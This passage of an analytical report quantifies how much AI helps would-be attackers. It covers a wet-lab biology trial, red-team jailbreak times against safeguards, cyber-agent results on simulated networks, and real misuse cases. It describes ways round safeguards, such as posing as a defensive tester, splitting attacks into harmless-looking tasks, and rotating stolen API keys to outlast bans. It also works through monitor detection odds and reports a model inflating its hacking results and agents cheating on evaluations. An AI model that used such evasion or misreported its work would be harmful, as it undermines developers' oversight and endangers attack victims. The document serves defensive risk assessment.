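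Another objection is that the participants didn't know how to get the most out of the models. They had four hours of general training, and 40% of the model group apparently never uploaded an image, although photographs are an obvious way to ask about a failed experiment. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over time, people with AI became less convinced that it helped them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have. METR's author concludes that trials like this may underestimate what the models can do in the real world, because people are slow to learn how to use them.

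The objection is reasonable, but some of the evidence for it is weak. The researchers could count uploads only to the OpenAI and Google models, so some of the 40% may have sent images to Claude. People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, though that comparison has the same problems as the one for tokens. And an attacker may be no better at prompting than the students were. The trial gives a fair estimate of what a typical novice gained in mid-2025, but it is a poor guide to what the most skilled user could have gained.

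Some critics argue that novices are the wrong people to study, because someone with training can ask better questions and recognise a bad answer. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with scientific degrees. Someone like that may be stuck on only one or two problems and need far fewer than 850 prompts. In the trial, prior biology experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped, but all the participants were near-beginners, so this result is not evidence about trained scientists. The best argument for studying novices is that they vastly outnumber experts, so even a small gain for each of them could matter. Both groups deserve study, but expert trials are harder to run, because experts differ widely in what they already know and success at original work is hard to define.

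The result surprised people who study these risks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 people to predict it in advance. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), thirty were biosecurity experts and seventeen were virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of trial participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 30% and 40%.

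After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that a repeat with 2026 models would have a success rate of only 7% in the model group, rising to 11% by 2030. They had overestimated the 2025 models and may now be underestimating later ones. Parry and colleagues note that AI benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

The survey also gives a rough idea of how much laboratory uplift would matter. The forecasters gave a 0.3% chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. When asked to suppose that a future trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without, they raised their estimate to 0.7%. The estimated risk slightly more than doubled, while the success rate rose fivefold, presumably because attackers face other obstacles and because some outbreaks would be accidental or caused by people who need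 no help from AI.

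## Red-teaming: how long safeguards hold a user back

Participants in the laboratory trial and in Anthropic's desk trials faced few or no safeguards. An attacker who uses a public model has to get past its safeguards first. Red-teaming measures how long skilled testers take to find a method that reliably gets useful answers. This is the evasion time, E(r) in the uplift model. It does not include time spent on the work of gaining uplift, which a user of an unguarded model can start immediately.

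### From ten minutes to seven hours

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. But when AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier one and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break the later one.

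Both times are for requests about biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gives the 40-fold figure without this condition. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, Davies (2025) reported that his team took about five hours to break one model for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. The time also varies by developer, since some companies' recent models took 30 minutes to break and others took five hours.

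The 40-fold rise also compares two kinds of work. The expert broke the earlier system in ten minutes by finding and applying a publicly known weakness, but had to develop a new attack for the later one, which took seven hours. If someone published the new attack and the developer didn't fix the weakness it exploits, the next person might again need only minutes. Davies himself calls attack time a "pretty rough metric".

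### Times from 2026

AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in 2026, but the published times are for cyber requests. According to OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI gave them, including long agentic tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version was better.

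In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before release, but AISI expects that further testing would find similar ones.

The six-hour result for GPT-5.5 is a large improvement if cyber requests were among the categories that took Davies's team ten minutes in 2025. It doesn't mean that safeguards had become slightly weaker since the seven-hour result. Test conditions also differ. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let AISI read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and see immediately how the classifiers labelled each message. An equally skilled outsider would have none of this access and would probably need longer.

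Developers also publish much larger figures for the total time spent looking for as many weaknesses as possible. These figures don't measure evasion time, because an attacker needs only one weakness. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing on automated attacks against GPT-5.6, and four private firms tested it for over a month. OpenAI says it dealt with everything the four firms found before launch.

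In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI estimates that an attacker with its tools could spend $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and under $300 to find one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, and puts the cost for those two above $14,000. Such estimates depend heavily on who is attacking. AISI succeeded against GPT-5.6 using expert testers with inside information, while FAR.AI combined publicly known techniques.

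OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average instead of two or three. But the same 8.5% of requests may get through every time, in which case an attacker would need only one attempt for those, and retrying the others wouldn't work.

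### One method for everything, or a new one each time

To turn any of these times into a delay for a whole project, a developer needs to know how many answers an attacker gets from each method before it stops working. If finding a method takes F hours and each method yields m fulfilled requests, the evasion time for r requests is

E(r) = F × ⌈r/m⌉

where the brackets mean that the number of methods is rounded up. When every request needs its own method, m is 1 and evasion time grows in step with the number of requests. When one method works for the whole project, evasion time is a fixed cost of F hours, however many questions he asks.

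The table applies this to the earlier project of 60 fulfilled requests, which takes 20 eight-hour days with an unguarded model. It assumes that an expert finds a method in seven hours and a novice in 70, though the novice's figure is invented.

| Answers from each method | Expert's evasion time | Expert's project | Novice's evasion time | Novice's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 hours | 21 days | 70 hours | 29 days |
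| 20 | 21 hours | 23 days | 210 hours | 46 days |
| 3 | 140 hours | 38 days | 1,400 hours | 195 days |
| 1 | 420 hours | 73 days | 4,200 hours | 545 days |

If a method that takes seven hours to find works for all 60 answers, the expert loses less than a day. After that, he is limited by how fast he can try out each answer and work out what to ask next. If each method yields only one answer, he spends most of the project on evasion and is delayed by more than seven weeks. This is why testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which Davies describes as a way to carry out harmful processes that need many interactions with a model.

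In most real cases, an attacker probably has to do some work once and some more for each request. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, so almost a quarter of the 60 questions might still go unanswered. If an attacker needed answers to five particular questions, and each had an independent 75% chance of being answered, he would get all five only 24% of the time. He would have to use another method, another model or a book to answer any that remained.

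### When an answer is only partly useful

A guarded model may also give vague, incomplete or wrong answers. Clymer and colleagues score answers from 0 to 1, so such an answer counts as only part of a fulfilled request. If each answer scores 0.5, the attacker needs at least 120 of them to match 60 full ones. At three answers a day, that takes 40 days instead of 20, even if evading the safeguards takes no time.

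Even this may overstate what the attacker gains, because partial answers don't always combine into a complete one. If every reply about a procedure leaves out the same crucial detail, the attacker still lacks it after ten replies, and a novice may not notice that anything is missing. AISI warns that its measure of whether a model complies does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

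The best jailbreaks reduce the quality of a model's work very little. OpenAI tested the strongest one from its automated search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0%, about an eighth of what an unguarded model could do, so a developer that counted every attempted task as fulfilled would overstate the help eightfold. After further repairs, the attack succeeded on none of the tasks, though that result applies only to this attack.

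### What expert hours mean for a novice

AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives a rough idea of how much skill helps. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model.

On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks (63) and 77% of the expert-guided ones (385) were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2% of the random attacks (18) and 46% of the expert-guided ones (231) were. An expert-guided attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak on Grok, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. Random search is an imperfect stand-in for a novice, who would not have FAR.AI's software to assemble and run the attacks. Experts also use knowledge from earlier models, so the hours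 they spend on one model understate the work behind a jailbreak.

But instead of inventing a jailbreak, a novice can copy one, as AISI's expert did in ten minutes, or pay someone who has one. FAR.AI says some of the jailbreaks it found used components from public forums and code repositories. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. FAR.AI's dollar figures estimate the cost of searching for a jailbreak, so they don't show what buying one would cost.

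An attacker can also choose a model with weaker safeguards, which may be why most novices in the Scale AI trial reported no difficulty with them. AISI found that the safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could be broken about as quickly as those on poorly defended closed models. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't fix that copy or ban the user.

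The time a novice needs to evade safeguards probably falls at one of two extremes. Novices who come across a working method may need minutes, while those who try to invent one may need weeks or give up. Multiplying the expert's seven hours by an average factor would therefore give an estimate that fits hardly any novices.

### Whether several hours matter

A delay of several hours would matter little to an attacker planning for months. Participants in the eight-week laboratory trial spent about 148 hours at the bench, so a seven-hour delay would have added less than 5% to that time.

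OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it is less concerned about a single biological or chemical answer getting past one layer of defence, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help with several steps. OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis, and the roughly 850 prompts per person in the laboratory trial support it. But the hypothesis is reassuring only about isolated failures, because a universal jailbreak gives an attacker the repeated help he needs.

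But an attacker will have to spend the seven hours again and again. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that OpenAI had turned off account bans for AISI's testers, so they could send as many suspicious messages as they liked. By the end of several months of attacks and repairs, any universal attack on the full system set off many warnings while the testers were developing it. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably flag a real attacker who tried this, and that the attacker would eventually lose their account.

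Bans can delay an attacker more than the search for a new method does. Suppose the expert in the table loses his account each time a method fails and needs three days to get another. At 20 answers per method, he loses two accounts and his project grows from 23 days to 29. At three answers per method, he loses 19 accounts and needs about 95 days instead of 38. An attacker who prepared several accounts in advance would avoid much of this delay. OpenAI can also restrict accounts without banning them. Those it judges to be higher risk get a version of Astra that refuses a broader range of cyber requests.

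How often an attacker has to find a new jailbreak depends on whether the developer discovers the current one. OpenAI could repair AISI's jailbreaks because AISI reported them, but an attacker would keep his secret. After a repair, he would need another seven hours only if the next jailbreak were as hard to find as the last. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, so blocking one would hardly have slowed an attacker down. On a well-defended model, the next jailbreak may be much harder to find. AISI believes that repeated repairs substantially strengthened OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025.

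Open models also limit how long safeguards on the best models can delay an attacker. AISI, citing outside data, put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025. If that gap persists, an attacker who can't break a leading model could wait less than a year for an open one of similar ability. AISI still sees value in the delay, because it gives defenders time to prepare.

The reply is therefore strongest for a long project on a closely monitored model that has no good substitute. It is much weaker when the attacker needs only a few answers, because he may spend the seven hours once and finish before a ban or a fix affects him. For that reason, six hours of protection against cyber requests may be less useful than seven hours against biological ones, even though the two times are nearly the same.

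## Cyber attacks: one instruction, thousands of model calls

An attacker who uses an agent may need to type only one more message after getting past the safeguards. In the laboratory trial, a novice whose cells died had to notice the problem, describe it to the model, read the reply and start again, so each difficulty took at least one query. An agent attacking a network handles most difficulties by itself. It runs a command, reads the error message, corrects the command and runs it again. Each round takes at least one model call but no further query from the attacker.

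AISI's test settings give a rough idea of how many model calls an attack can involve. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) describes a setup that replaces an agent's earlier work with a summary once the record passes 130,000 tokens, so no single call can use much more than that. In AISI's longest simulated attacks, an agent can spend up to 100 million tokens. Under similar settings, spending them all would take at least about 700 calls, or about 1,500 if the average call used half the limit, and all of these calls would count as one query.

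Other measures of effort are more useful to defenders, who include both the model's developer and the owner of the network under attack.

| Measure | What a defender can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Tokens | How much work the agent did, and which tasks a limit would put out of reach |
| Model calls | How many chances the developer has to notice the attack and stop it |
| Money | Who can afford the attack |
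| Machine hours | How fast the developer or the network's owner has to respond |
| Attempts | How much an attacker gains by trying again |

### From chatbots to agents

In the early trials of hacking with AI, a person did the hacking and the model only gave advice. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a trial with 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each spent an hour on hacking challenges with a search engine, then an hour on different challenges with a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 405b. The researchers timed each phase of the attacks. Everyone had access to the model in the second hour, so practice may explain part of any gain.

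A larger trial, which RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, avoided this problem by assigning people at random. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave 157 people three complete attack chains to work through. Half could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills, but the trial's estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant.

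Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both comparisons exclude everyone who failed. If AI enabled some slow novices to finish challenges they would otherwise have given up on, their long times would make the time saved look smaller than it was.

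The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, a pattern that resembles the chess player's curve. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them a mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, more than it helped with every step. Refusals slowed some participants down. Half of those with AI received at least one refusal, and 40% of that half, or a fifth of the whole AI group, needed three or more follow-ups.

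RAND then gave the same challenges to agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a program that lets Claude models run commands on a computer. The agents solved every challenge, each in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. People with chatbots had eight hours and almost never solved the harder ones. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and intervened only when a process got stuck.

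The improvement can't all be due to the switch from chatbots to agents, because the models were also newer. No novices took part in the second test, but Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible given how simple the prompts were. For challenges like these, a trial that counts a person's queries to a chatbot now measures a slow way of using AI.

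There is less evidence on people who work with agents. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, held a 72-hour contest in November 2025 between 120 teams with agents and 958 without. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of the teams with agents completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others, and the advantage in solving challenges was largest among lower-ranked teams. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* reports a speed gain of 1.4 times across all teams and 4.1 times for elite teams. Perhaps agents helped weak teams solve challenges they would otherwise have failed, while strong teams mainly saved time. But teams chose whether to enter with an agent, and more skilled or better equipped teams may have done so more often.

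*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice for almost a year. On five challenges, it compared the results the novice got using an agent to those of 29 earlier contestants. One person is too few to estimate a typical gain.

### A 32-step attack

The challenges in these trials are mostly *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which the attacker breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. To test longer attacks, AISI built a *cyber range*, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

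AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for two more models. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the earlier checkpoint had never finished it.

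AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that the model finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts with the same token limit. This success rate is lower, but Kimi K3's developer later released the model's weights, so account bans can't limit how many attempts people make.

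### What a larger budget buys

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that none of the models tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An attacker who splits 100 million tokens into five runs of 20 million each may therefore get nothing, while a single run with all 100 million may succeed.

On AISI's shorter tasks, success rises more smoothly with the token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds five points, going from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds five points, and adding five more takes another 20 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks became solvable only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

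An agent generally needs more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. AISI describes the relationship as roughly proportional, although token use in these examples grows faster than task length, and individual tasks vary a great deal. AISI also estimates that the best models, given 2.5 million tokens, succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to about 14 hours, which is an extrapolation because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours.

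A developer who used these thresholds to cap the tokens each user can use would have to keep lowering the cap, because McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve the same cyber tasks with fewer tokens. The cap would also stop legitimate programmers from using agents for long jobs.

At some point further tokens stop helping. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint was still gaining steps at 100 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer one had nearly stopped gaining before it used that many, when its average was high but still below the full 32 steps. An attacker whose agent is stuck may do better to start a new run.

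Money is a weak barrier at these budgets. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. A widely quoted estimate of $12,500 for a Mythos Preview run is far too high because, as Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* explains, it applies Anthropic's rate for text the model writes, $125 per million tokens, to every token. Text the model reads costs $25 per million tokens, and an agent uses most of its tokens rereading its own record. Even $2,500, the price if the model only read text, may be too high, because developers often discount repeated text.

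The price of a run can also be misleading, because a cheap run that always fails is worthless to the attacker. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the leading models of its time. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the budget tests, proposes measuring *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a run costs $85 and succeeds 30% of the time, a success costs about $283. This figure is high when the budget is too small for anything to work, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway.

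### How long a defender has

Agents can leave a developer little time to act. If a run makes 1,500 calls and each takes an assumed 20 seconds, including the time to run commands, the run lasts a little over eight hours. An attacker can start ten runs at once and still wait only about eight hours, so total machine hours are a poor measure of elapsed time. A developer that reviews suspicious accounts the next morning may find that the attack is over.

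But an agent also gives the developer many more chances to catch the attack. Suppose an automatic monitor has a 0.2% chance of flagging each call, and a flag ends the run. Over 1,500 calls, the chance of stopping the attack is 1 − 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%. Half of all runs would end within the first 350 calls, less than two hours in. If the monitor checked only the attacker's single query, it would have one chance. As with queries, a disguise that works on every call would remove most of this advantage.

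### Trying again

An attacker whose first run fails can start another. If every run has the same independent chance of success p, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three runs is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The table applies the formula to the results on The Last Ones.

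| Model | Finished runs | Chance in 3 runs | Chance in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 27% | 65% | 29 |
| Mythos Preview (April) and GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 66% | 97% | 9 |
| Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 6 of 10 | 94% | over 99.9% | 4 |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate success rates precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval), so the chance of at least one success in three runs could be as low as 19% or as high as 96%. The difference between 3 and 6 successes could also be luck, since a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time if the two checkpoints were equally good. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is another reason to think it was better.

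Assuming that attempts are independent is reasonable for separate runs on the same simulated network, where nothing carries over between attempts. It is much less reasonable for a range of real targets. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest capture-the-flag tasks on every attempt. It failed the sixth at least some of the time, but solved it on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Success depended much more on the task and the budget than on luck, so repeating a run that was too short would have helped much less than allowing a longer one.

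Networks may differ in the same way. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance per attempt against half of all company networks and no chance against the rest. Its average success rate is 30%, but three attempts on a randomly chosen company succeed only 47% of the time, compared with 66% if every network had a 30% chance. If the agent always succeeds against 30% of networks and never against the others, further attempts on the same network add nothing. A criminal who doesn't care which company he robs can get around this by attacking many. With an average rate of 30%, he can expect three successes from ten companies, however the chances vary between them.

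Real attempts also affect one another. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using the progress another model had already made on the same system. A second attempt can therefore be easier if the victim hasn't cleaned up after the first, but it can be harder if a failed first attempt alerted the victim, who can then fix the vulnerability or cut off the intruder's access.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several shorter ones on tasks other than the cyber tasks. Splitting the budget helped least when the agent's actions changed its environment, as they do in hacking. The 30-million-token threshold on The Last Ones suggests that splitting also helps less on cyber tasks, at least when the individual runs are short.

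### From a finished range to a finished crime

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than many real networks. They have no active defenders and little intrusion-detection software, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. An agent that makes thousands of attempts that set off alarms may do well on a range but get caught within minutes on a well-defended network.

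Some scores may also be too high. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A shortcut that works only because of how a test is designed would not help an attacker.

The agent also starts inside the network, whereas a real attacker has to get in first. After taking over the network, he still has to steal something valuable or extort a payment without getting caught. If he has a 50% chance of getting in, a 30% chance of then taking over the network and a 20% chance of then getting paid, his overall chance of success is 3%. The steps the agent doesn't do may also take more of his own time than the 20 hours of expert work it replaces, particularly if he has to negotiate with a victim.

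A cyber range has no control group, so its results show what an agent can do but not how much it helps a particular person. With the same instruction and the same number of tokens, an expert who could have finished The Last Ones alone saves perhaps 20 hours of work, while a novice who could never have finished it gains a new ability.

AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges. Sperisen and colleagues also want tests with active defenders, although these cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill. Defenders can use AI too, and tests that give only the attacker an agent don't account for this.

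## Records of real misuse

Real attackers face the defenders that cyber ranges leave out, and records of what they did sometimes include a number of prompts or a length of time. The largest collection of these records is Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying campaign, and The Japan Times (2025) reported on an extortion case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* describes a breach of Mexican government systems that Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company, investigated. The figure for an explosion in Las Vegas comes from police findings reported by Tom's Hardware.

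| Case | Messages or requests | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations, 2025 | No count | Victims hit within about a month | The Japan Times |
| Espionage against about 30 targets, 2025 | Thousands of requests at the peak | Bans over ten days after detection | Anthropic |
| Breach of nine Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | Over 1,000 prompts | Two and a half months | Live Science |
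| Takeover of a company's cloud systems, 2026 | No count | About 3 hours | Anthropic |
| Attacks on about 30 AI companies, 2026 | No count | About 4 days | Anthropic |
| Hacktivist campaign against 42 targets, 2026 | No count | A month | Anthropic |
| Planning of bird flu experiments, 2026 | Thousands of messages | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| Grant application for poxvirus research, 2026 | No count | About an hour | Anthropic |
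| Deceptive dating apps, 2026 | About 2.36 million messages | Two weeks | Anthropic |
| Las Vegas vehicle explosion, 2025 | A long list of questions | One hour | Tom's Hardware |

These times measure different things. The hour in Las Vegas is active time, while the three hours cover one stage of an attack. The ten days are counted only from when Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

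In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic believes that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it calls GTG-1002. A handful of the attempts succeeded.

The operators chose the targets and built a program that passed small technical tasks to many copies of Claude. To get around its refusals, they claimed to work for a security firm doing defensive tests and split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic does not say how long this evasion took. A later case suggests why splitting helps. When an Iranian malware developer made openly malicious requests, Claude refused nine out of ten, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent once he broke the work into pieces.

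Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 campaign. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic estimates that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. If each target counts as one campaign, 30 targets would have required at most 180 such decisions. The true number was probably lower, because most break-in attempts failed and would not have reached the later decisions.

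The full report gives two examples of how Claude and its human operator divided the work. To find and exploit a weakness, Claude spent one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes. To extract a database, Claude spent two to six hours and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If the operator's shortest times went with Claude's shortest, and the longest with the longest, the operator supplied 3–5% of the combined time. Anthropic attributes a larger share, 10–20% of total effort, to people, perhaps because that figure includes choosing targets and directing the campaign.

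Live Science reported that experts disagreed over whether this was the world's first AI-powered cyber attack. There is good reason to be cautious about how independently the model worked. Anthropic inferred Claude's share of the work from the speed, number and pattern of requests. Several requests a second is too fast for a person to type, but an ordinary program can send them. The operators' program also tracked the attack and moved it from one phase to the next, so some of the model's apparent autonomy came from that program.

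Claude also claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic also overstated the speed in its first announcement, giving a rate of thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

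These doubts matter less for counting queries than for judging what the model can do alone, because the operators typed very little whether the model or their program was directing the work.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It then investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. It gives no date for the first query, so outsiders cannot tell how long the attackers had before the bans began. In those ten days, an agent working without a break could finish 60 four-hour tasks, although Anthropic presumably banned some accounts much sooner.

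### A thousand prompts

The extortion case of 2025 involved more human direction. Anthropic describes a criminal who used Claude Code against many international targets "in a short timeframe". The Japan Times reported that he had attacked his victims within the previous month and demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000. There were seventeen victim organisations, which over a month is roughly one every two days. The month is uncertain, because the newspaper was writing in late August and Anthropic later dated its findings to June.

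Of the cyber attacks in the table, only the Mexican breach has a count of the attackers' prompts. They sent more than 1,000, which led to more than 5,000 commands, or about five per prompt. Gambit attributes about 75% of the remote hacking activity to Claude. The attackers took tax and identity records on 195 million people, along with millions of vehicle and property records.

Novices given AI in the eight-week laboratory trial sent almost as many prompts, about 850 on average, and 95% of them failed to complete the core tasks. The novices had to carry out the advice by hand, whereas Claude Code could act on each prompt itself. The Mexican attackers may also have been far more skilled at their task than the novices were at theirs.

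Accounts of the breach differ on how many attackers there were, how many organizations they targeted and how long it lasted. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports that the attackers used Claude for about a month against ten agencies and a financial institution. Check Point, another security company, describes a single operator who compromised nine agencies between late December and mid-February. Live Science describes a small group active for two and a half months. A thousand prompts averages about 33 a day over one month, or about 13 a day over two and a half months.

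Gambit found that the attackers needed only 40 minutes to jailbreak Claude, a negligible delay in a campaign that lasted weeks. But Claude continued to refuse or question some requests throughout the campaign, so the total evasion time was longer. The 40 minutes are best read as the time taken to find a first working method (F in the earlier formula).

The developers seem to have done little to shorten the campaign. Check Point reports that researchers discovered it only after recovering material from the attackers' servers. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This order of events suggests that at least some accounts stayed open until outsiders reported the campaign.

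OpenAI's role is disputed. In The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), the company says it identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules, its tools refused to comply, and it banned the accounts. Gambit says the attackers used GPT-4.1 to produce 2,597 reports on data from 305 servers. Both accounts could be accurate if the model refused requests that were openly about hacking but sorted files, which looks like office work.

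### Hours, days and stolen keys

Several attacks in Anthropic's 2026 report moved faster than any daily review of accounts could. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for large data thefts, started with one developer's stolen access token, which works like a password, and had full control of a company's cloud systems about three hours later. In another attack, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

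A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, or one about every three hours. He had found one method that worked and repeated it with small changes, so he probably did most of the thinking for the first attack. He also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

One French-speaking hacktivist tracked 42 targets, mostly political parties, media organisations and their suppliers, and broke into at least 14. His success rate of one in three is only coincidentally close to the 30% that Mythos Preview achieved on AISI's range. He could choose weakly protected targets, but he had to break in from outside and used weaker Claude models.

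An espionage group based in China ran agents around the clock to look for unknown flaws in network equipment. In one month, one of its workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws. Two of the operators were undergraduates studying computer engineering. Each search involved thousands of calls to a tool that translates finished software back into readable code, so counting only the operators' messages would have missed almost all of the work.

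Some of these attackers had little to fear from a ban because they used stolen API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach a model. The hacktivist ran his entire campaign on stolen keys, and his software rotated between them. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. To the developer, such activity looks like it comes from the paying customer who owns the key, and if the developer blocks that key, the attacker moves to the next one. In the earlier calculations, replacing a lost account took three days, but an attacker with a stock of stolen keys may need only a few seconds.

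### Slow work on weapons, pathogens and fraud

Outside cyber crime, the clearest example of help accumulating over time is a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code and another reviewing it. Within hours of test-firing a rocket, apparently without success, its members returned to Claude with questions about what had gone wrong, which they could not have asked before the test.

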